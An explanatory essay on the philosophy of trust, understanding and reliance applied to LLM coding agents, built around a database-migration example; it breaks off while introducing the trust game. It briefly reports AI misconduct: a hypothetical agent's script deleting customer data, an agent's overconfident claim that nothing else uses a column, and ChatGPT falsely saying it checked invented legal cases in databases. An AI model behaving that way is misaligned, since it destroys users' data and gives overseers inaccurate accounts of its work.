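# Can large language models be trusted, and do they understand? What the answers mean for working with AI coding agents

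## What is being claimed when someone says a model can be trusted, understands or learns?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do coding agents, which are programs that read a software project, edit its files and run commands over many steps. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 63 percent of professional developers were already using AI tools in 2024.

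People who work with coding agents often talk about them as they would about a colleague, saying that they trust an agent, that it understands their code, or that it has learned from a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are true, false or a misuse of the words, and experimenters have tried to find out what underlies them. The dispute has practical consequences because people use the idea of understanding to decide how much to check. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls the concept indispensable for this purpose and gives the example of a doctor who must decide how far to trust a model's output.

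### From a language model to a coding agent

The model itself only takes in a sequence of tokens (words, punctuation marks and pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers that adjust each one based on the text before it. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

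The numbers that govern this calculation are the model's weights, which are set during training. In the first and longest phase, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A second phase uses sample instructions with good answers, and human ratings of the model's output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. After training, the weights don't change in ordinary use.

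What changes from one moment to the next is the context, the text that the model can take into account at one time: instructions, files, earlier messages. The context has a limited size. A product may also keep logs, notes or user profiles outside the model and paste parts of them into a later context. Lin calls these three stores parametric, contextual and external memory, and blames much of the confusion about models "learning from chats" on a failure to keep them apart. (There is a slow route from chat to weights as well, since a company may use its logs to train a future model.)

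A coding agent is a model run in a loop by software that treats certain outputs as commands, such as "search the project for this word" or "run the tests". The software carries out each command, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Each call is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole can work as a controller that picks its next action based on the result of the last one. This can improve performance a lot. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an older model to online genetic databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So when a developer says "it understands our code", "it" could mean the model or the whole agent. Two developers who use the same model with different tools, files and instructions have different agents, and a claim that is true of one may be false of the other.

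### One task and three remarks

Suppose a web shop stores each customer's name in a single database column, `full_name`, and a developer wants separate columns for given name and family name. She asks an agent to change the schema (the definition of the database's tables and columns) and repair the code that reads from it. The agent searches for the column name, writes a script to alter the database, edits a dozen files and runs the tests. The first version of the script, run on a test database, deletes the old column before copying the names out of it. She points this out, and the agent rewrites the script. For the rest of the afternoon, every similar script it writes copies the data before deleting the old column.

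Later she tells a colleague: "I trust it." "It understands our code." "It has learned not to do that."

These remarks can be challenged on different grounds. Taken literally, "I trust it" describes the developer and could be true even if the agent were terrible. The colleague would dispute the suggestion that the agent deserves that trust. Whether "It has learned" is true depends on the kind of learning one has in mind. Her correction is in the context, but the model's weights haven't changed, so a new session may start without the correction unless she or the software saved a note. People argue most about "It understands our code", and it best shows how many different things a critic or a defender might mean.

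### Four verdicts on "it understands our code"

The colleague might say that the remark is a category mistake, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing and so is confused, which is a different failing from being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast" as examples, and notes that these sound wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5". On this view, software can no more understand something than a number can have a colour. Test results, however good, can't support or undermine this view, because it is a claim about the concept. Arguments for or against it have to address what competent speakers use "understand" for and whether anything in that use rules out programs.

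Or the colleague might think that the remark makes sense but is false. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes this view of mental states in general. It argues that people instinctively assume anything that converses with them has beliefs and feelings, and that this assumption is wrong for language models, which have no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence inside. Since this is a claim about the inside of the network, findings about what happens there can count for or against it. Keller and Eisenmann review studies that found artificial neurons that activate for specific concepts, and circuits that support reasoning in several symbolic steps. Such findings are some evidence against a flat denial of understanding, but very little against a denial of feelings.

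The line between "confused" and "false" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* mention the possibility that philosophers may reasonably disagree over whether category mistakes are false or have no truth value. A rough practical test is to negate the remark. Someone who says "this agent doesn't understand our code, the other one does" is treating understanding as something an agent could have, and so is no longer treating talk of an agent's understanding as a category mistake.

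On a more favorable view, the remark is true in a restricted sense. Lin defines functional understanding as, roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and holds that current models have a substantial amount of it in bounded domains but lack the embodied, experiential kind that people have. The developer could gather evidence for this. Suppose the shop has a nightly report that builds its database query from fragments of text, so a search for `full_name` misses it. An agent that recognizes that the report will break and fixes it has used information about the project in a way that a plain text search can't. One success is weak evidence, however. Lin recommends testing whether a capability survives small changes to the task and examining failures in realistic use. If the agent passes, the developer can say that it understands this code for the purpose of this kind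 of change. She hasn't shown that it will do as well on another project, let alone that it has any stake in the result.

The remaining option is to keep the remark without deciding whether it is literally true. This is as-if attribution, which means describing a system in mental terms because doing so helps predict its behavior. The evidence for such a description is that its predictions succeed. The idea has a long history.

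### Dennett's intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways that someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. In the physical stance, the player traces the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. In the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that each part does its job. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has information about the board and goals such as checkmate, and then working out the most rational move.

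For Dennett, calling a machine an intentional system means only that one can predict and explain its behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Whether it "really" has them did not matter to him, and calling them "Intentional whatnots" instead would not change the predictions. He considered adopting this stance a pragmatic decision, and noted that a chess player can always refuse to adopt it against a computer, but will then be checkmated.

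The developer uses the same method when she says, "It thinks nothing reads that column, because of the old comment at the top of the file." The remark predicts that the agent will delete the column and suggests correcting the comment as a remedy. She can say this without supposing that the agent really thinks. But, as Dennett pointed out, the method's predictions assume that the system is well designed, and they fail where the design is weak. If the developer reasons, "It wants to keep the customers' names, so it won't delete them," she assumes the very thing that went wrong on the first attempt. Dennett's answer was that people can switch stances at will, so an opponent can reason about a machine's goals and a repairman about its wiring. When an agent ignores an instruction, checking whether the instruction was still in the context is usually more useful than asking what the agent wanted.

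*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well the stance works for language models by checking whether a model's various outputs fit a single underlying state of belief, so that a researcher could predict one output from others. Describing early models this way wasn't especially productive, but highly capable models behave coherently enough for the description to predict their outputs well. The tests covered only single decisions, though, and left the multi-step work that coding agents do to future research. The paper also acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

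Writers disagree about whether predictive success is evidence of something more. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, perhaps even indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rejects this inference, arguing that the stance is a strategy with no metaphysical implication and that increasingly sophisticated behaviour of this kind shouldn't be taken as proof of real intentionality. Much of this disagreement depends on what "belief" is taken to require. The free-will paper defines a belief as an internal picture of how the world is, and a desire as a picture of how it should become or a ranking of possible outcomes. Under these definitions, a strong predictive record supports the claim that a model has beliefs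 in a restricted sense. If belief also requires consciousness, or a life in which things matter, the predictive record does little to settle the question.

A second worry is that this way of talking can mislead the people who use it. Even a thermostat can be said to "perceive" that the room is cold, "want" it warmer and "think" that closing a switch will help. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses this case to ask when mental description is useful. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and saying "it is looking for food" captures what these have in common, which a physiological account would miss. A thermostat has one input and one switch, so a mechanical description is enough. By Bennett's standard, a coding agent that reaches the same result by searching, reading the tests or querying the database is a much better candidate for mental description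 than a thermostat. Yet *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that such description is a harmless shortcut for thermostats but a source of real confusion for language models, because their outputs are sophisticated enough to sustain it long after it has stopped being merely convenient. Both points seem right, which would make mental language most useful for the systems where people are most likely to forget that they adopted it for convenience.

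### Reliance, trust and calibrated trust

Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, whatever one feels about it. Trust involves something more, but fields differ on what that is. Many philosophers look for goodwill or a commitment in the trusted party, while psychologists and engineers mostly look for a measurable state of mind in the person who trusts.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed the engineering research and distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A developer in a hurry may merge an agent's changes that she doesn't trust, and another may trust the agent but still do the job by hand because explaining it would take longer.

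Their central idea is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and it leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is too little trust for what the system can do, and it leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their possible benefits. Lee and See also describe resolution and specificity, which both matter for coding agents. Resolution is how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent agent and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function and moment instead of the system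 as a whole. If the agent nearly always edits the reading code correctly but sometimes writes scripts that destroy data, a single level of trust will be wrong for at least one of those jobs. Calibrated trust would be high for the edits and low for the scripts, and it would change again if the agent lost access to the tests.

The definition of trust most used in psychology comes from research on people in organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. Vulnerability is central to this definition, and they argue that people can cooperate without trust where strong controls remove the risk. A developer who has a fresh backup,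 uses a test database and reads every line risks little, and may be relying on her safeguards more than on the agent.

Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, and nobody will take the risk of bringing him any. According to Mayer and colleagues, trust rests on three perceived qualities (together with the truster's general readiness to trust):

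- Ability is skill within some domain. A good analyst may deserve trust with the figures and none with an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

Ability is fairly easy to apply to a coding agent, but the other two qualities are harder. Lee and See matched the three qualities to a machine's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers made it. They added that automation "lacks intentionality", so any goodwill belongs to the designers. They wrote this long before agents could explain their own changes in fluent English, and the four verdicts partly concern whether it still holds. A psychologist can measure trust without settling that question, because Mayer and colleagues require only that the truster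 *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. A developer's trust may therefore be real and fit the definition even if that perception is mistaken.

### Trusting models, and models that trust

The phrase "trust and language models" covers two questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether people can or should trust models. Here the model is what Mayer and colleagues call the trustee, and the answer depends on how reliably it performs and whether it can have integrity or benevolence at all. The second is whether a model can itself be a trustor, one that trusts the people, files and other programs that supply its context.

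Between two people these questions usually arise together, since each is aware of the other's behaviour and intentions and adjusts to them. Lee and See found no such symmetry between people and machines. They describe an experiment in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurization plant and could hand over control of a pump. An automatic controller always took over, but some participants thought it was a second operator. Their willingness to delegate depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to others, while the willingness of those who knew it was a controller did not. The experimenters suggested that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

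A coding agent nevertheless acts on what others have written. Suppose a comment in the shop's code reads "column no longer used" and the agent deletes `full_name` because of it. The developer can ask whether she was right to trust the agent. She can separately ask whether the agent trusted the comment or only continued a text that contained it, but she can't answer that from her record of the agent's past successes.

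## Can a person trust a language model, or only rely on it?

Suppose the agent's script goes wrong on the live database after all, and the shop loses its customers' names. The developer will be disappointed. Most philosophers who write about trust think we can tell whether she could have trusted the agent or only relied on it by asking whether she would also be right to feel betrayed.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, she argued in 1986 that disappointment is the right response when someone we merely relied on fails to perform, whereas failed trust can amount to betrayal, or at least a let-down. The owner of a broken alarm clock has grounds only for disappointment, as does the owner of a shelf that gives way under a vase, Katherine Hawley's example in the Internet Encyclopedia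 of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

People can also rely on each other without trust. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) recalls Baier's best-known example, the people of Königsberg who supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk. If Kant had stayed at home one afternoon, they would have had no grounds for complaint against him. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) describes a careless tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits can rely on him to get her taxes right without trusting him.

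Trust is reliance plus something else. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, calls this the "extra factor". Whether anyone can trust a language model depends largely on what that factor is.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier held that to trust someone is to rely on them to act out of goodwill toward the person who trusts, and not out of selfishness or indifferent habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, so goodwill looks unnecessary. It also seems insufficient because, as Richard Holton pointed out, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Karen Jones tried to repair the view in 1996 by adding that the trusted person should be favorably moved by the thought that someone is counting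 on her. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement and kept the requirement of responsiveness, because she thought a broad enough definition of goodwill would cover almost any positive motive.

Holton proposed that trust is reliance from a "participant stance", which means treating the other as a person of whom one can expect and demand things. This involves more than taking Dennett's intentional stance, which is only a method of prediction.

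Hawley's account of trust doesn't appeal to motives. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague misjudges quantities, always brings too much lunch to work, and lets a friend eat the leftovers. The friend relies on her but doesn't trust her to feed him, because she has never made a commitment to do so. Now suppose the two regularly eat together, and she describes what she will bring tomorrow while he says how much he looks forward to it. If she then turns up with nothing, he has some reason to feel betrayed. Distrust, for Hawley, means believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

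Hawley's account is interesting to apply to coding agents because they often write sentences that look like commitments. If a colleague wrote "I'll copy the names across before I drop the old column", that would be a commitment.

Some philosophers also recognize a looser kind of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes affective trust, which someone can betray, from predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will perform. The developer clearly trusts her agent in the predictive sense, so the dispute is about whether she can trust it in the affective sense.

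### The sceptical argument

Sceptics about trust in AI reason roughly as follows:

1. A person can trust only something that could betray her.
2. Only something capable of goodwill, of commitment, or of being moved by the fact that someone is counting on it could betray her.
3. Language models are capable of none of these.
4. So a person can rely on a language model but can't trust it.

If this conclusion is right, people who feel trust toward a model are mistaken about what kind of thing it is.

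*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues in detail that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. It criticizes guidelines from a European Commission expert group that asked for trustworthiness from AI technology itself as well as from the people and organizations behind it. Ryan breaks trust into five components: confidence that the other party will do something, belief in its competence, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and some view of its motive. AI can meet the first three, and those are sufficient on what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about performance. But Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. People sign peace treaties with parties that have broken their word before, so trust can't depend only on a record of good performance. On the accounts that he thinks do describe trust, the trusted party must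 either care about the person who trusts it or be something that can properly be blamed, and AI meets neither requirement.

Ryan uses a story from Herman Tavani to show how odd talk of betrayal becomes. Tavani imagines telling the robot chauffeur of his self-driving car to run a red light because his wife urgently needs a hospital, and the robot refuses. He writes that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, since its programming left it no freedom to do otherwise.

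Ryan was writing about systems built for limited tasks. He argues partly that any emotional reaction from such a system is a predefined, programmed response. That description fits language models poorly, because nobody writes their replies in advance. He also argues that the system feels nothing, so nothing matters to it. This second claim doesn't depend on how the replies are produced, but for language models it needs its own argument, because it can't rely on the replies being programmed.

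In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary of his journal article, Pepijn Al argues that trust serves to signal "I'm counting on you." A trustworthy friend treats this as an extra reason to keep a secret, so trusting her lowers the risk that she'll tell. Al argues that dogs and hospitals can also respond to trust, but a car is no less likely to break down because its driver trusts it, and YouTube's recommendations don't improve for viewers who trust them.

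Language models complicate the comparison because, unlike a car, a model can respond to being told that someone relies on it. If the developer types "I'm counting on you to keep these names" into the context, the sentence may well change the resulting script. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers a similar instruction, "be careful and answer truthfully", and replies that for the model these are only more words that shift the output statistically. Al's argument therefore has to require that the trusted party grasp that someone depends on it and treat that as a reason to act, not just that its behavior change. Whether a model could do this is a question about understanding, which the car example can't answer.

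Pritchard's version concerns sources of information. He thinks a trustworthy informant must at least present what she believes to be true. His example, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist who teaches evolution, and teaches it well, because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. But a pupil who gave up his own creationism because of her lessons, and then found out that she believed none of it, would feel that she had betrayed his trust. A language model fails the condition more thoroughly than she does because, in Pritchard's view, it doesn't understand its own output and so can't believe or disbelieve any of it. He compares it to a thermometer. He also doubts that agents will be different, since people usually describe them as extensions of the same technology, though he leaves the argument for that to others. Nearly all of this depends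 on the claim that language models don't understand their output, and Pritchard notes that some people dispute it.

### "Cannot trust" and "should not trust"

*Intentional machines*, a paper that defends trust in medical AI, distinguishes the objection that trusting AI is conceptually confused from the objection that it is dangerous. Critics often conflate the two, and Ryan raises both. His second objection is that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Some philosophers have argued that nobody has enough control over a system that learns and acts by itself to answer for what it does. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because its software makes its own decisions. He thinks that people who say they trust eBay trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud, and merely rely on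 the website and its algorithms.

This charge could be right even if the numbered argument fails, and vice versa. It is also partly empirical, since it implies that people who talk of trusting AI will excuse its makers from responsibility. Viehoff cites research by Malle and Ullman in which people who thought they could judge AI agents as trustworthy were no more likely than others to assign those agents full moral responsibility. That is evidence against the idea that the word "trust" alone confuses people, but companies could still profit from the word. *Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, goes further than Ryan's warning about responsibility and argues that trying to build the public's relationship with medical AI on trust is "at best, ineffective".

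### Trust as not asking questions

One group of replies denies premise 1. C. Thi Nguyen holds that trust is reliance with an unquestioning attitude. As Viehoff explains the view, someone who trusts a thing immediately accepts that it will perform and tends to deflect questions about whether it will. Climbers trust ropes in this sense, and everybody trusts the ground. The attitude is useful because nobody could get much done if they kept checking everything they depend on. On this account, a developer who has stopped opening her agent's changes before merging them trusts the agent, whether or not it could betray her.

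On this view, Kant's neighbors would count as trusting him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, although he had promised them nothing and may not have known that they relied on him. So Nguyen's account loses Baier's distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. It also has difficulty with cases in which one person seems to trust another while still checking what they do.

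Magnus accepts that people can take an unquestioning attitude toward objects, but denies that anyone *ought* to take it toward a chatbot. He argues that we should believe a chatbot's output only after reflection, and this attitude is a disposition against reflecting. His objection doesn't refute Nguyen's definition, and it helps explain what is wrong with the developer who no longer looks at migration scripts. She trusts the agent, in Nguyen's sense, on the same job where it has already gone wrong.

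In *Trust does not need to be human* (2020), Ferrario, Loi and Viganò also reject the assumption that trust must work as it does between people. They were answering the bioethicist Joshua Hatherley, who had argued that medical AI lacks the motives that trust between people requires. On their account, trusting AI roughly means relying on it without monitoring it.

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrea Ferrario makes this idea a matter of degree. He treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a measure of how efficient that reliance is. He holds that reliance on AI should be appropriate, efficient, and based on the system's objective capabilities. In decision-making, whether reliance is appropriate depends on how well the person and the system perform together. The less monitoring someone needs to do for the same gain, the more she trusts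 the system, so any reliance involves some trust, though perhaps very little. Ferrario's aim is partly practical, because researchers can measure monitoring, and systematic reviews have found that experiments on trust in AI have little coherent theory behind them.

Ferrario's account doesn't easily fit the developer in a hurry, who merges changes she doesn't trust because she has no time to read them. If her reliance happens to be appropriate, she seems to count as having a high level of trust because she checks so little, though she would say the opposite. Ferrario's third condition helps a little, since the agent's capabilities aren't her reason for relying on it, but this shows that her reliance is badly founded, not that she distrusts the agent. He doesn't expect everyone to agree, and suggests that trust may turn out to matter less than reliance in dealings with AI. A sceptic could accept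 most of his framework without calling the quantity "trust".

### Function, developers and artificial commitments

Philip Nickel keeps the moral side of trust but argues that a person can trust one thing and blame someone else when it fails. On his account, someone trusts a system when she gives it discretion over something valuable and expects that it *ought* to serve its purpose. A doctor can therefore literally trust a diagnostic tool and blame its designers if it fails. Nickel thus also denies premise 1, because on his account the trusted thing need not be capable of betrayal as long as someone is responsible for it.

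Tying trust to function fits many ordinary judgments. We can say that a smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has failed to do what it was supposed to do, without imagining that it cares. But Viehoff objects that if the designer is the proper target of our sense of betrayal, the designer was also the proper target of our trust. A coding agent's function is also harder to identify. A diagnostic tool has a fairly definite purpose, but a purpose like "Move these names into two columns without losing any" comes from the developer at the time of the task, and it isn't obvious that the company that trained the model ever took responsibility for it.

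Perhaps people who say they trust a model really trust its developers. Al and Ryan both recommend directing trust there, and Durán and Pozzi, who attribute a position of this kind to Margit Sutrop, call it the reductive account. This account is compatible with all the premises, since it holds that people can only rely on the model but can really trust the people who make it. However, someone's attitude to the model can differ from their attitude to its developers. A programmer may think poorly of a company's motives and still find its agent excellent at database work, or admire the company and give the agent nothing important to do. If "I trust it" just meant "I trust its developers", these combinations would be hard to describe.

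Other philosophers deny premise 3. On the agency-based accounts that Durán and Pozzi describe, AI systems have agency and intentionality in a minimal sense and can take on commitments. Even Jones, whose view of trust the sceptics often borrow, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", though she didn't think that every machine qualified. The agent's message about copying the names first is the obvious candidate for a commitment. But people are normally answerable for the commitments they break. When the developer points out that the column has gone, the model can produce an apology as fluently as it produced the promise, and if she closes the session, the model's weights keep no record that it owes her anything. Defenders of minimal commitments have to explain why these still count as commitments, or build systems that retain their commitments after a session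 ends.

### Redesigning the concept

Viehoff thinks both sides should ask which concept of trust it would be best to use, instead of looking for the one people already have. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering. For example, astronomers chose the 2006 definition of "planet", which excludes Pluto, for its explanatory power. On this view, premise 1 is a proposal about how to use the word "trust", and the sceptic needs to give reasons for adopting it.

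To compare accounts of trust fairly, Viehoff sets four tests that philosophers on both sides already accept. He applies them to agent-centered accounts, such as those of Baier, Jones and Hawley, and to accounts that allow trust in objects, mainly Nguyen's.

| A concept of trust should... | If only agents are open to trust | If trust is unquestioning reliance |
|---|---|---|
| separate trust from reliance | The trusted party can respond to expectations | The person who trusts has stopped checking |
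| explain what trust achieves | People cooperate because they live up to what others expect of them | People extend what they can do by handing things over |
| account for feelings when trust fails | Betrayal, by someone with motives | Shock, when something one had stopped questioning gives way |
| make sense of distrust | Someone has a commitment, and others decline to count on it | People keep questioning a thing, even if they have to use it |

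The third test seems to clearly favour the sceptic, since an object can't have motives. Viehoff in effect responds by denying premise 2. Broken trust between people often falls well short of full betrayal. For example, a teacher whose student misses an online appointment is slightly annoyed. Viehoff suggests that cases of broken trust share a sudden reversal of expectations. A violinist whose bow fails in the middle of a concert experiences this too, and feels more than disappointment. But surprise seems a poor substitute for betrayal. An alarm clock that has worked for ten years and fails on the morning of an exam also overturns its owner's expectations, and an alarm clock was supposed to be the standard example of reliance without trust.

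Viehoff finds no concept of trust clearly better than another, provided that everyone uses the same one and knows which it is. But speakers may apply "trust" to software while keeping expectations that only make sense for people, which is the confusion that worries Ryan and Al. Viehoff replies that people could remove this mismatch either by no longer using the word for software or by changing what they take it to imply.

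Viehoff leans toward the wider concept of trust, which includes software, because it also makes room for distrust. If software is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is also the wrong kind of thing to distrust, and users can only decline to rely on it. Viehoff thinks users need the emotional distance, anger and resentment that come with distrust when large companies deploy systems that people can't easily understand or avoid. He also thinks expressing distrust may push designers to do better. The argument is original, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that people can call the software unreliable and direct their distrust and anger at the company, where they might have some effect. Viehoff concedes that the effects of changing how people use these words are partly an empirical question.

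### Can a model give its word?

A coding agent produces claims as well as code. It may finish the schema change with the message "All tests pass, and nothing else uses `full_name`." If a colleague wrote this, the developer could take the colleague's word for it. According to the assurance theory of testimony, this is a special way of coming to believe something, because the speaker vouches for the claim and takes responsibility for its truth. The hearer is then entitled to complain if the claim is false. A thermometer, by contrast, provides evidence about the temperature but doesn't vouch for it.

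Magnus argues that language models are like the thermometer, which we can rely on but not trust. When a student tells him that she comes from Vermont, he believes her, which presupposes that she knows where she comes from and is being sincere. Someone can be sincere only if what she says could differ from what she believes. He argues that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they have neither the knowledge nor the sincerity that ordinary testimony needs. Anyone who thinks they have some version of these must show that it is relevantly like ours.

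A defender of models might answer that vouching is a public act that doesn't depend on private belief. The creationist teacher doesn't believe her lessons, but she and her school are still accountable for them. This is a reasonable point, but it makes accountability the requirement instead of belief, and the model doesn't meet that requirement either. If the message about `full_name` is false, the developer can't hold the agent accountable in any way that matters. A company could vouch for its agent's reports, as a school does for its teachers' lessons, but the assurance would then be the company's.

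The developer can still treat the message as evidence, the way she would treat an instrument reading or a claim on an unfamiliar website. Magnus asks how well the usual ways of judging such claims work on chatbots, and finds problems with all five that he considers:

- Authority: a chatbot has a model of how people talk and no separate grip on the world they talk about, so he denies that it could be an authority on anything.
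- Style: people who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can produce expert prose whether or not the content is right.
- Plausible content: a reader can reject absurd claims, but can't accept a claim because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot gives no reliable sign of when it is only guessing.
- Calibration: getting familiar questions right is poor evidence about the next one. ChatGPT could describe a well-known argument about risk in science fairly well and then badly misdescribe a related thesis with an obscure name.
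- Sampling: asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little, and a reader who is going to consult better sources anyway may not need the chatbot.

The problem with style is worse in conversation. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how users can experience a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person, and argues that this encourages unwarranted trust in its answers.

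Magnus's examples come from 2023. In one, two lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. A coding agent can now run the tests or query the database, and the software around it can record the commands and their results. So the developer can read the test runner's output instead of taking the agent's word that the tests pass.

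The claim "Nothing else uses `full_name`" is harder to check. From a log, the developer can see that the agent searched for the name and found no other uses, but not whether it was the right search. A plain text search misses the shop's nightly report, because the report pieces its query together. For claims like this, the developer has to know something about how the code might hide another use, or ask the agent for a different kind of search.

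A good record doesn't fully solve the problem either. Pritchard argues that people can't trust models as they trust other people, or even as they trust objects. Trust in an object, he argues, requires safety as well as reliability, and an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. No sensible person would trust a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump.

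The agent's later scripts are somewhat like this, since they apparently came out right only because the developer's correction was still in the context. She couldn't tell from her count of successful scripts how easily the next one might go wrong, but she could if she knew why the scripts had improved. Pritchard's standard may count against people too if it is used to judge models in general, because people's claims can also easily turn out false on some subjects and not on others. It seems more useful applied to one task at a time. The standard also applies to outcomes, which the developer can make safe without improving the agent. With a tested backup, a bad script could not easily cause the shop to lose its customers' names.

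### What the dispute changes for the developer

On the question of who answers for the lost names, the two sides are closer than they sound. Ryan and Al look to the people who build and use AI, and Nickel, who allows real trust in the tool, also sends the blame to its designers. Only those who believe that agents have commitments of their own might add the agent to the list, and it couldn't compensate anybody. The practical work lies in dividing responsibility among people, and here Hawley's idea of commitment is helpful even for a sceptic. If the vendor promised that the agent would ask before running any command that deletes data, and it didn't ask, the vendor has broken an undertaking to the developer. If she switched that safeguard off to save time, much of the responsibility is hers. (Agents that exceed explicit instructions make the division harder, and bear on what to delegate in the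 first place.)

Resentment toward the agent makes less sense. Al observes that blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn won't change the routes it suggests, while blaming its developers might. A coding agent is a little different, since the developer's complaint about the first script did change the later ones. But the useful part of her complaint was the information that the copying has to come before the deletion, and she could have supplied that without anger. On Viehoff's view, her resentment might still do some good if it reached the company that makes the agent. Resentment toward a vendor that broke a promise is fitting on almost any account.

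The dispute matters most for checking an agent's work. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car. By then, the trust seems to have gone. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is different, because the lender limits the damage without watching the driver. The developer's backup is like the insurance, and reading every line of every script before it runs is like following the car. Nguyen and Ferrario would conclude that a developer who checks everything doesn't trust her agent, or trusts it very little.

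Between people, this creates a dilemma, because a colleague who finds out that someone has been following him home may feel hurt and cooperate less. If the sceptics are right, the developer has no such relationship with her agent to damage, so she only has to weigh the time and attention that checking takes. She can read every migration script, skim the routine edits, and change how closely she checks whenever the agent's performance gives her a reason to, without wronging anybody.

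## Can a language model trust anyone?

The developer's agent acts on what people and other programs tell it. The developer says she has taken a backup. A comment in the code marks the `full_name` column as unused. A second agent, working on the nightly report, says its tests pass. If the first agent deletes the column because of these claims, has it trusted anyone?

Researchers who say a model trusts someone may have measured any of three things. Some ask the model to rate someone, usually with a questionnaire. Others make it stake something on a partner or decide whether to take advice, and record what it does. A few alter the numbers inside the network and check whether the model relies more or less on what others claim.

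A model can also describe trust between other people, which is a separate skill from trusting someone. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a series of conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. It judged the trust between them "moderately strong" when the professor assigned a serious task, and strained after the student missed his deadlines. These judgments are sensible, but GPT-4o did not itself rely on the professor or the student.

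### The trust game

Economists often measure trust by how much money one player sends another in a two-player game. The first player, the trustor, gets $10 and decides how much of it to send to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee can then return some of the money or keep it all. Suppose the trustor sends $4, so the trustee receives $12. If he returns $6, she finishes with $12 and he finishes with $6. If he returns nothing, she has only $6.

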